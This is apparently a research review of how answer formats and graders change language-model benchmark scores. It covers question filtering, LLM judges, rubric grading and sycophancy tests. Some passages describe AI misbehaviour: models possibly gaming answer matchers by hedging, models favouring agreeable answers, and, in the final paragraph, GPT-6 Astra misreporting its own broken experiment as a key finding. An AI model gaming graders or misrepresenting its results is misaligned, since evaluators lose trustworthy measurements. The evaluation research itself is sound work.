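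*Check The Scoreboard* attributes this to users' preference for models that respond well to feedback. Asking models to reconsider their answer once also improved agreement with Arena, which fits that explanation. But letting a model answer until it is correct also separates models that rank the right answer second from those that rank it last. This partial knowledge may help with written answers too, whether or not the user gives feedback.

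None of the six schemes gives some distractors more credit than others for reflecting a better understanding, so the results don't test weights like Lin and Singh's. They do suggest that a multiple-choice question can provide more information than right/wrong scoring uses. Answering until correct also takes the most compute of the six schemes, because a model may need several turns per question.

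### What weighting could do for models

In the physics experiment, weighting the wrong options helped because the rubric also gave partial credit for wrong answers. Free-response tests of language models usually mark a short answer right or wrong, and with that marking the same weights would make multiple-choice scores track free-response scores less closely. If Lin and Singh's rubric had given credit only for correct answers, right/wrong scoring of the options would have matched it perfectly. The weighted scores on the roller-coaster question would have correlated with that rubric's scores at only about 0.44, by the earlier calculation.

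Partial credit for wrong choices also can't close the gap between multiple-choice and free-response scores by itself. Models already score higher when they see the options, and partial credit would raise those scores further.

Where graders give partial credit, for example for a worked solution to a physics problem, weighting the wrong options could in principle work for models as it did for students. But Lin and Singh's weights applied to mistakes that students had made without seeing any options. A model that tries each option in turn, or picks the one nearest its own answer, can choose a distractor worth 0.8 without the understanding that the 0.8 is meant to reward. Weights would be easier to justify for models that finish their work before they see the options, although picking the nearest option would still cause some errors.

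The best argument for weighting is that it might rank models more accurately by making better use of each question. The Arena comparisons are mildly encouraging, but neither uses free-response scores. To test whether weighting helps predict those scores, someone would have to estimate the weights on one group of models, use them to predict another group's free-response scores on the same questions, and check whether the predictions are more accurate than those from a simple count of right answers.

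## Turning choice questions into free-response questions and grading the answers

The measured gap between multiple-choice and free-response scores is only as reliable as the free-response score. That score can underestimate ability because removing the options can make a question unclear or unanswerable, and because a grader can reject a good answer.

### What happens to a question without its options

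Some multiple-choice stems don't work as free-response questions. Without the answer options, "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" has dozens of good answers, and "Which of the following statements is true?" has no sensible answer.

Other stems look complete but have several defensible answers. In the MMLU-Pro question about the cell components that bacteria lack, the official answer lists six, including the nuclear membrane, histones and mitochondria. A student who wrote "a nucleus, mitochondria and lysosomes" would satisfy most biology teachers, but not a grader who insists on all six. One of the distractors, "Centrioles, lysosomes, microtubules", also names only parts that bacteria generally lack. The student therefore has to choose the fullest list, which is impossible without seeing the others.

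Raman and colleagues filtered MMLU-Pro with two text rules. They dropped stems that referred to the options, and stems that didn't end in a full stop or question mark, such as "While training the rats, the trainers have to be". This kept 7,130 of the benchmark's 12,032 questions (59%), and 63% of the questions in a collection of older benchmarks. Some of the remaining questions still couldn't be graded by program. A law question with options such as "State law, because..." requires a reason as well as an answer, and their program couldn't compare reasons.

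Text rules wrongly accept some questions and wrongly reject others. The bacteria question passes both rules, while "Which of the following is the capital of Sweden?" fails even though it can be answered without the choices. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that they probably lost some usable questions.

Chandak and colleagues used a stricter procedure. DeepSeek V3 rated how well each MMLU-Pro question could stand alone, and they kept the roughly 5,500 that scored at least 8 out of 10, less than half of the benchmark. Two people then checked whether each question in a sample of 800, balanced across subjects, was specific enough and had a single correct answer. They rejected 38%, leaving 493. If that rate held for all 5,500, about 3,400 questions would be usable, less than 30% of the benchmark.

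Other papers filter out different kinds of questions. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) excludes questions that ask what "best describes" something, since the best description depends on the other options. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) screened 4,958 medical questions and removed those that ask for the one false statement among true ones.

Rewriting questions keeps more of them usable than deleting the options does. For *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a language model rewrote 1,050 questions and, where the original had several correct statements, specified how many points the answer must contain. That would fix the bacteria question, but it also gives a hint. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found a suitable change for 68% of its questions, but made only the self-contained ones open-ended. For others, the model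 had to list all the correct statements. Rewriting can also change the answer, as it did in about 8% of the rewrites that Liu and colleagues had checked.

### Why the surviving questions are a different test

Filtering changes the mix of subjects. In Chandak and colleagues' data, science and mathematics questions more often had a unique answer, so their share grew and the shares of law, psychology and history shrank.

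The multiple-choice score has to come from the same filtered set of questions as the free-response score, because filtering can change the mix of subjects. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of science and humanities questions, and a model scores 90% on the science questions and 70% on the humanities questions when given options. Its overall score is 80%. If filtering leaves four science questions for every humanities question, the model's multiple-choice score on the remaining questions is 86%. If its free-response score on those questions is 70%, the gap is 16 points, but comparing 70% with the published 80% would give a gap of only 10.

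Even if the gap between multiple-choice and free-response scores is correct for the questions that were kept, it may not apply to those that were dropped. The kept questions tend to have short, unique answers, and the two formats agreed best for students on questions like these. But numerical questions also let a model try each option in turn, which widens the gap. The gap on a typical law question could therefore be larger or smaller, and we can't find out which by deleting the options if the question then has no clear answer. A company choosing a model for legal work should put little weight on a ranking from the filtered set.

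### Grading by program

Exact match is the simplest method. A program ignores details such as capitalization and punctuation, and accepts the response only if it is otherwise identical to a reference answer.

Exact-match grading rejects many correct answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), people checked 141 answers to factual questions and judged 115 correct. Exact match rejected 48 of those 115 and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so it would put the models' accuracy at 48% instead of 82%. That 34-point error is about twice the gaps of 15 to 17 points between multiple-choice and free-response scores that were measured with language-model graders on other questions in 2026. Accepting any response that contains the reference answer reduced the wrongful rejections to 19 but let in 2 wrong answers.

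Checking symbolic equivalence works better for mathematics. A program reads both answers as mathematical expressions, simplifies them and checks whether they are equal, so that 1/2 matches 0.5. The reading step is the most likely to fail. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) notes that one widely available checker mostly compares character strings and so can't recognise equivalent expressions. Math-Verify, a more capable checker, can still fail on unusual formatting or on problems with several answers, according to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025).

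### Grading with a language model

A language model can grade answers that no program can parse. It can grade them with or without a reference answer, but these are quite different tasks.

A judge without a reference sees only the question and the response, so it more or less has to solve the problem itself. In the question about the depth of a well, a judge that leaves out the sound's travel time will mark 44 m correct. When Chandak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini as judges, more than 80% of the models' grading errors came from accepting wrong answers. Such errors raise free-response scores and make the format gap look smaller than it is.

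In answer matching, the grader is also given the reference answer and only has to check whether the response agrees with it. Chandak and colleagues told the grader that a response must contain at least as much information as the reference. A more specific response is acceptable, so "Labrador" matches "dog". Numbers must agree to within 1%, so if the reference depth of the well is 40.7 m, an answer of 41 m passes and 40 m fails.

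Matching works badly when a question has more than one correct answer. If a question asks for a prime number between 20 and 30 and the reference is 23, a matcher working as intended would reject 29, even though it is also correct. A judge without the reference could check that 29 is prime.

### How well answer matching works

Chandak and colleagues tested the methods on answers by Qwen2.5-7B to the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. They took Math-Verify's verdicts on its free responses as the truth and measured agreement with Scott's pi:

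| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Picking the option to which the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 as a judge without the reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as a matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as a matcher | 0.98 |

A reference answer helped the grader more than size did. The small matcher, which has 1.7 billion parameters and was given the reference answer, reached a pi of 0.97. Because Qwen2.5-7B solved about half the problems, that pi means the matcher graded about 98.5% of the answers correctly. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters but no reference answer, graded about 86% correctly.

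The first three rows reflect a change in the model's task rather than grading errors, because grading a letter is easy.

Natural-language answers are a harder test for automated graders. Chandak and colleagues used web searches and calculators to grade about 800 responses each from GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. They then compared the graders on the 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both annotators considered suitable. The larger matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. Multiple-choice grading and judges without a reference answer agreed with the humans much less.

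Later checks on short answers gave similar results. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and two annotators graded 400 answers. The model's kappa was 0.97 with one annotator and 0.93 with the other, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.95. In *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, agreement between the same grader and people ranged from 0.88 to 0.98, depending on which model wrote the answers.

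These studies mostly show that matchers apply a reference answer as people do, not that the reference is complete. Chandak and colleagues' annotators also worked from the reference and followed nearly the same rule as the matcher, that a response must cover everything in the reference. If that rule is too strict for the bacteria question, the annotators and the matcher will make the same mistake.

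Feng and colleagues tested this by having annotators label 400 answers to trivia and search-engine questions from an existing dataset. The annotators looked up the facts without seeing the references. About 30% of the answers that the dataset marked wrong were correct. Three language-model graders that saw only the references gave correct answers 16 to 20% less credit than they deserved and gave wrong answers only 3 to 7% of full credit. When the grader also received a note of facts from Wikipedia, the loss on correct answers fell to 8%.

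Models may be able to manipulate matchers, though Chandak and colleagues did not test this. The matching instructions allow a response to include additional correct answers. A matcher might mistakenly give credit to a model that replied "41 m, or possibly 44 m", whereas a multiple-choice test would require it to choose one answer. Chandak and colleagues suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only under a matcher.

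### What grading costs

Chandak and colleagues added up the cost of testing 17 models on both benchmarks. Free response cost no more than multiple choice when DeepSeek V3 matched the answers, and it could cost less with Llama 4 Scout, even though grading multiple choice only requires reading a letter.

The saving comes from shorter answers, since all 17 models wrote more when they saw options. They typically solved the problem first, and if their result wasn't on the list, they tried again or went through the options one by one. The extra text cost more than a short call to a matcher.

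This comparison includes the cost of running the models but not the human work. Each annotator spent about five minutes on each GPQA-Diamond question, or roughly 16 hours for all 198. This work is needed only once per benchmark, and Chandak and colleagues have published the filtered questions for others to use.

### The case for keeping the options

In *PRISMM-Bench*, Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats and kept multiple choice. Their benchmark tests whether models can find inconsistencies in scientific papers, such as a figure that contradicts the text, using 384 real cases that peer reviewers pointed out. They had eight models describe the inconsistencies in their own words. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GLM-4.5V then rated from 1 to 5 how well each description matched the known inconsistency.

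The three judges disagreed enough to move some models by two or three places. Without seeing the relevant part of the paper, Gemini ranked InternVL3.5 38B sixth, GPT-5 ranked it fourth, and GLM ranked it third. Kendall's tau, calculated from the published ranks, is 0.86 between Gemini and GPT-5, 0.57 between GPT-5 and GLM, and 0.43 between Gemini and GLM. GPT-5 could also give the same answer different scores on different runs.

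The judges disagreed mostly about the middle ranks. All three put Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 in the top two places. Gemini's average ratings for the models it ranked third to sixth ranged only from 2.46 to 2.22, so a slight difference in strictness could reorder them. Selch and colleagues also report that judges favoured their own model families, but the rankings give mixed evidence for this. Gemini and GPT-5 each ranked themselves first when they saw the relevant part of the paper, but without it Gemini ranked GPT-5 first.

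These results are compatible with those of Chandak and colleagues because the grading tasks differ. Deciding whether "41 m" matches "40.7 m" is a yes-or-no question with a clear rule, whereas rating how closely two descriptions of a problem match is a matter of degree. A model might also find a real inconsistency that the reviewer missed. But longer answers don't always cause such trouble. *JFinBench* (2026), which includes forms and essays from Japanese finance exams, reports closely matching scores when a second language model regrades the answers.

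Keeping the options also has a drawback, because they can give away the answer. In a pilot of *PRISMM-Bench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right option 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper. Selch and colleagues had to rewrite the options in a rigid data format to bring this down to 34.0%, still above the 25% expected from guessing.

### Scoring rules matter in both formats

Before anyone can grade a response, a program usually has to find the answer in it. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, showed how much this step matters by generating one set of answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems and scoring it under three rules:

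| Rule for finding the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Take the last number in the response | 90.37% |
| Take the number after a marker of four hash signs | 87.87% |
| Look for phrases such as "the answer is", or a closing equation | 54.59% |

The text was identical each time, but the last rule did badly because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working. A careless rule alone can therefore produce a 36-point gap.

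Length limits can distort scores in a similar way. The same model scored 93.18% with a limit of 1,024 tokens but 51.55% with a limit of 256, because the shorter limit cut off 59% of its responses. Models tend to write more when they see options, so a tight limit could lower the multiple-choice score more than the free-response score and make the gap between them look too small.

Multiple-choice scores can also depend on the scoring method. Verma scored one model on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Three gave results between 75% and 77%, and the fourth gave 21%, which is below chance. The fourth method used the probability of each answer letter at a point where the model wasn't about to give its answer.

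*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) found smaller but more typical errors with eight models on a corrected version of MMLU. When the models reasoned step by step, a program that searched for phrases such as "Answer: C" found no answer in 8.2% of responses. The models averaged 57.6% with this program and 60.3% with xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers.

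But xFinder sometimes answered the question itself. When Molfese and colleagues gave it responses that didn't choose an option, the larger version still picked a letter 59% of the time in one test. About two-thirds of those letters were correct, so a model graded this way would get credit for answers it never gave.

### How much of a gap can come from grading

A grader's effect on a score depends on two rates, the share of correct answers it accepts (q₁) and the share of wrong answers it rejects (q₀). If θ is the true accuracy, the expected score is

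p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating both rates from a sample that people have graded, then solving for the true accuracy:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a model scores 90% on a set of questions with answer options and 70% on the same questions without them. If the free-response grader accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 95% of wrong ones, the model's true free-response accuracy is (0.70 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 76.5%. The format gap is then 13.5 points instead of 20, so grading errors produced about a third of the measured gap. If the grader accepted 98% of correct answers and rejected 98% of wrong ones, the corrected gap would be about 19 points.

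The direction of the grading error depends on the model's accuracy. A grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 95% of wrong ones underrates models with a true accuracy above 33% and overrates those below it. A strict grader therefore exaggerates the gap between multiple-choice and free-response scores for most models, while a lenient one can hide it, especially for weak models.

The correction depends on the accuracy of the two rates. If they are estimated from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, their uncertainty alone could shift the corrected accuracy by about 5 points either way, so the gap could be anywhere from 8 to 19 points. In this example, it would be better for a person to read all 150 answers that the grader marked wrong, because they include every error that exaggerates the gap. If 38 of them turn out to be correct, the free-response score rises to 77.6% and the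 gap falls to 12.4 points. The true gap can't be smaller than that, because correcting any wrong answers that the grader accepted would widen it.

An imperfect grader shrinks the differences between models but should leave their order intact if its error rates are the same for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where the rates differed. On MMLU-Pro biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B, but two judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points below Qwen. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with shared rates made the error larger, so each model needs its own human-graded sample.

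For short answers with a complete reference, a good matcher should change the gap by only a point or two. In Suzgun and colleagues' news test, three graders gave free-response scores within one point of each other, so the choice of grader can't explain the 16-point gap. The graders could still share errors, since all three may reject the same correct response if the reference list leaves out valid answers. A grader that rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 3% of wrong ones is close to the worst case in Feng and colleagues' data. It would give a model with a true accuracy of 60% a score of about 49%, adding 11 points to the gap.

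Better grading can't fix a question that can't be answered without its options. If 10% of the questions are like this, and a model gets 90% of them right with options and none without, they add 9 percentage points to the gap between its multiple-choice and free-response scores. The safest way to measure the gap is to score both formats on only the questions that at least two people have judged answerable without options.

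## Explanations, long answers and behaviour

Most comparisons of multiple choice and free response use questions whose answer is a number, a name or a phrase, because a grader can check those against a reference. These short answers are also the free responses most similar to multiple choice, since the question already fixes what the answer must contain, although the test taker still has to produce it.

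A student can answer a question about the normal force on the roller-coaster cart with one number. To explain why riders feel light at the top of the hump, the student must decide which facts matter, such as the curved path and the downward acceleration, put them in a sensible order and justify each step. The explanation can also be partly right. A student may know that the track pushes up with a force smaller than the cart's weight but blame this on an imaginary force that throws riders outwards.

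*Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark that compares human and model reasoning, criticises fixed choices for leaving little room for synthesis and justification, and for ruling out partial credit. Lin and Singh's weighted options show that partial credit is possible in principle. But no weighting can measure how well someone selects and orders material, because whoever wrote the options has already selected and ordered it.

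Graders usually score long answers with a rubric that gives points for specific content. *FrontierScience* (2026) uses a 10-point rubric for its research questions, with some points for intermediate steps, and counts a score of at least 7 as a success. The threshold can determine which model looks better. Suppose one model earns 7 points on half the questions and 0 on the rest, while another earns 6 on every question. The first model has a higher success rate (50% versus 0%) but a lower average score (3.5 points versus 6).

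### Matched questions about long recordings

Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *LongAudioSpan*, compared four-option multiple choice with rubric-graded, open-ended answers on the same questions. They tested audio-capable models on 1,080 questions about recordings lasting from ten minutes to over two hours. Language models wrote the questions and rubrics, and people checked every item against the recording.

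The rubrics' essential criteria check the direct answer, with a weight of 1, and their supporting criteria check further details, with a weight of 0.5. Language models judge each criterion, and the answer's score is the weighted average. For example, one question asks about a recording's acoustic environment. The essential criterion is identifying a dry studio with close microphones, and the supporting criterion is noting the absence of echo and background noise. An answer that meets only the essential criterion scores 1/1.5 = 67%, whereas picking the studio from the multiple-choice list earns full marks.

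The format comparison covers five commercial models, which chose the right option 68.6% of the time. Their free-response answers averaged 53.8% on the rubric for questions they got right in multiple-choice form and 34.1% for questions they got wrong.

Huang and colleagues also measured how well the multiple-choice result separates strong free answers from weak ones, using the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen free answer from the questions a model got right with options has a higher rubric score than one from the questions it got wrong, with ties counting as half. If the free answers scored 90 and 40 on two questions the model got right, and 60 and 10 on two it got wrong, the answer from the first group would score higher in three of the four possible pairings, for an AUC of 0.75. A value of 0.5 means the multiple-choice result carries no information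 about the free answer, and 1 means every free answer in the first group scored higher than every one in the second.

The AUC for the five models together was 0.65:

| Model | Right with options | Average rubric score | AUC | Rubric score when right with options | Rubric score when wrong with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni Plus | 74.5% | 50.8% | 0.66 | 56.0% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4% | 49.3% | 0.65 | 54.9% | 34.4% |
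| Qwen3.5-Omni Flash | 68.1% | 42.3% | 0.61 | 46.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.2% | 54.4% | 0.62 | 59.9% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.0% | 41.2% | 0.71 | 51.1% | 25.1% |

Gemini 3 Flash ranked fourth on multiple choice and first on rubric-graded answers, while the other four models stayed in the same order. Kendall's tau is only 0.4 because of that one model's change in rank. The difference between the first two columns also doesn't measure the effect of format alone, because one column is the share of right answers and the other is average partial credit.

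Lucky guesses explain some of the low AUC. GPT-5.4 got 40.9% of the questions right from the question and options alone, without the recording. If the five models did equally well on questions whose answers they had missed in the audio, they would have known 47% of the answers and guessed another 22% correctly, so about a third of their right choices would be guesses. If their free answers to those guessed questions were no better than their free answers to the questions they got wrong, the AUC for the questions they knew would be about 0.72. Even then, a right choice would be a fairly weak sign of a good free answer.

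### Right in one format only

Huang and colleagues also sorted the answers into clear successes and failures. They counted a free answer as a pass if it scored at least 80% on the rubric and as a fail if it scored 20% or less. About 39% of answers fell in between. The rest split as follows, as percentages of all answers:

| | Free answer passes | Free answer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Right with options | 21% | 19% |
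| Wrong with options | 6% | 15% |

Among the clear cases, a model that chose the right option was only slightly more likely to write a good answer than a bad one. Scott's pi for these four figures is about 0.17, lower than the 0.26 that Chandak and colleagues found for a small model on competition mathematics.

One question in the "right with options only" group asks when a customer testimonial begins. All five models recognised the correct time, 08:12, in the list, but none gave it without options. Two quoted the testimonial's opening sentence but gave the wrong time for it.

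The options can also mislead models. On a question that called for a summary, all five models gave the right answer in their own words, but none picked it from the list, and four chose a more dramatic distractor. Such cases are about a third as common as the reverse, but they show that a model can choose the wrong option even when it can produce the right answer.

Much of the difficulty of the free answers comes from timing. On questions about when something happens, the average rubric score was only 53% of the multiple-choice score, the largest drop for any type of question. Models are also instructed to cite timestamps in their free answers. A wrong timestamp on a supporting detail halves the credit for that detail, but leaving the timestamp out carries no penalty, so a model can lose points by following the instructions.

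But timing can't be the whole explanation. The AUC was between 0.62 and 0.66 for perception, understanding and reasoning questions alike, and most understanding and reasoning questions don't mainly ask for a time. Huang and colleagues also scored content separately from timing for four of the models, which earned 58.8% of the credit on the essential content criteria.

The choice of judge is probably a smaller concern. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found that with an explicit rubric, differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores and differences between judges only 0.2%. But a rubric, like a reference answer, can be incomplete.

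### From recordings to physics derivations

Audio questions may not represent reasoning about text, because a model first has to find a few relevant facts in an hour of sound. In one baseline, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a detailed written description of each recording instead of the audio. It scored 80.2% with options and 56.5% on the rubric, a difference of about 24 points. The difference was also about 24 points for Qwen3.5-Omni Plus, which received the audio. Difficulty processing audio is therefore unlikely to be the main reason why rubric scores are so much lower. Huang and colleagues don't give an AUC for GPT-5.4, so it's unclear whether the model scored well on the rubric for the same questions it got right with options.

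Physics benchmarks often leave explanations ungraded, even when they aren't multiple-choice. In *PHYSICS*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected problems from the exams that physics students must pass before starting doctoral research. To make grading reliable, they kept only subquestions that ask for a final result. They marked 752 of 3,482 subquestions (22%) for deletion because these asked for proofs, explanations or drawings. GPT-6 Astra solved 90.4% of the test problems that had no figures, which is impressive but doesn't show how well it can write proofs, explain its answers or draw.

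The research questions in *FrontierScience* give credit for intermediate steps, but they have no multiple-choice version for comparison. The closest evidence from science and mathematics comes from Ren and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.5 scored 10 points lower when only answers with a proper derivation counted. Both scores are for free responses, so this drop is in addition to any gap between choosing an answer and producing one.

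A direct test in physics would give the same models the same problems with and without answer options, and grade the final answer and derivation of each free response separately. The two grades could differ on the friction question, for example. A model can reach 8,460 N by balancing the forces or by trying sine and cosine until a number looks plausible, and only the derivation would show which it did.

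### Choosing the approved answer

Some tests use multiple choice to measure behaviour instead of knowledge. A test of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, might describe a user with strong political views who asks the model for its opinion. The options include agreeing with the user and resisting the pressure to agree. A model could recognise the approved option and still flatter users in conversation, so a good multiple-choice score might overstate how well it behaves.

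*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared the two formats on 220 matched questions with five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Besides sycophancy, the tests covered MMLU, facts about AI, TruthfulQA and BBQ, a test of social bias. Some BBQ questions ask which of two people did something when the passage doesn't say, and a model that relies on a stereotype will name one of them. Gringras subtracts the multiple-choice score from the free-response score. The table reverses this to match the rest of the report, so a positive gap means a higher multiple-choice score. The gaps come from unrounded scores.

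| Test | With options | Without options | Format gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | 9.2 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | 1.0 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | −4.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | −5.7 |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | −19.6 |

The MMLU result fits the pattern for other knowledge tests. Blind guessing among four options would account for about 6 points of the 9.2-point gap. Three of the 50 questions also referred to the answer options. Without those three, the gap in the ordinary single-prompt setup falls from 8.8 points to 6.0.

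The gap on facts about AI is not statistically significant, but the test had only 10 questions. The gap's 95% confidence interval runs from −15 to 16 points, so the true gap could be as large as the one on MMLU or larger.

On the other three tests, the models scored better without options, the opposite of what one would expect if they merely recognised the approved answer. On sycophancy, choosing at random between agreeing and resisting would score 50%, so at 33.7% the models must have favoured the option that agreed with the user. Gringras suggests that seeing the agreeable answer on the list may explain the low score. Another possible reason is that a free answer can set out both sides without taking either, while a list forces a choice.

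### How much the grader could explain

The two formats also had different graders. A program read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, and Gemini 3 Flash judged the free-response answers, with separate instructions for each test. A lenient judge could therefore produce a negative gap even if the models behaved the same in both formats.

On BBQ, lenient grading could plausibly explain the whole gap, because it would only have to affect about 5% of answers. A language model checked 30 of the free answers for lenient grading and found none, but with an error rate of 5%, a sample of 30 would contain no errors about a fifth of the time (0.95³⁰ = 0.21). The judge may also apply a different standard from the answer key. When the passage identifies the person, an evasive answer is wrong on the multiple-choice test, but a judge looking for bias might accept it.

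The sycophancy gap is harder to explain this way. If the models were really as sycophantic in free response as in multiple choice, the judge would have to pass about 30% of the sycophantic answers by mistake. The gap also varies greatly between models, although the same judge graded all of them:

| Model | Not sycophantic, with options | Not sycophantic, without options | Format gap |
|---|---|---|---|
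| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | −2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | −32.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | −16.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | −31.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | −14.3 |

For the judge's errors alone to produce these gaps, it would have to pass 57% of Claude's sycophantic answers but only 7% of GPT-5.2's. Such a large difference is unlikely, though the judge could be more lenient towards some models' styles than others. Human grading of the free answers would help settle this.

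GPT-5.2 ranks first with options, but Claude ranks first without them. Gringras takes this as evidence that the format can reorder models, but the sycophancy comparison has only 70 questions. In a larger multiple-choice test of 500 sycophancy questions from the same study, Claude led GPT-5.2 by 49.0% to 42.5%, so GPT-5.2's lead with options may be peculiar to the smaller set. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the main model Gringras used to build the testing software, and Gringras calls for an independent team to repeat the work with a different model.

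Behaviour is even harder to grade without an answer key. Another of Gringras's tests checks whether models refuse dangerous requests and help with harmless ones. When GPT-5.2 regraded a sample of answers, its grades agreed closely with the original scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA (kappa 0.93 and 0.95), but much less on refusals (0.49).

### When software removes the options

Companies often put a model inside software that calls it several times, which can unintentionally change a question's format. Gringras tested one such design, which splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately and combines the results. The calls that answered the parts rarely included the answer options, but the final call did. This design lowered scores on the four safety tests by an average of 7.3 points.

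Gringras then added the options to every call for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. This recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models but none for Llama 4. Gringras also instructed the models to consider the options, so the recovery may not come from the options alone.

Hiding the options this way had a different effect from asking for a free response. On the 500 sycophancy questions, Claude's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama's rose by 18.8, while the average over five models barely changed. But Claude had gained more than any other model when writing free answers to the smaller set. Neither a multiple-choice score nor a free-response score for the model alone would have predicted these results inside the software.

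Even the free-response versions only test what a model writes when asked a question. They can't show, for example, whether it would approve a user's faulty plan halfway through a long task. Testing that would require giving the model such a task and watching what it does.

### A tie on benchmarks and a gap at work

Models with similar benchmark scores can also differ widely on longer work. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Epoch also tried both models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), writing in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

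The 17 points can't be attributed to multiple choice, because the index is not purely multiple-choice. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that it has separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch's work tasks also differ from benchmark questions in that models have to gather context and use tools.

Models that nearly tie on the index don't always have such a gap elsewhere. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were also close on the index, both averaged 65% on Epoch's work tasks. This is the share of rubric items a model met, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of runs returned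 no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.
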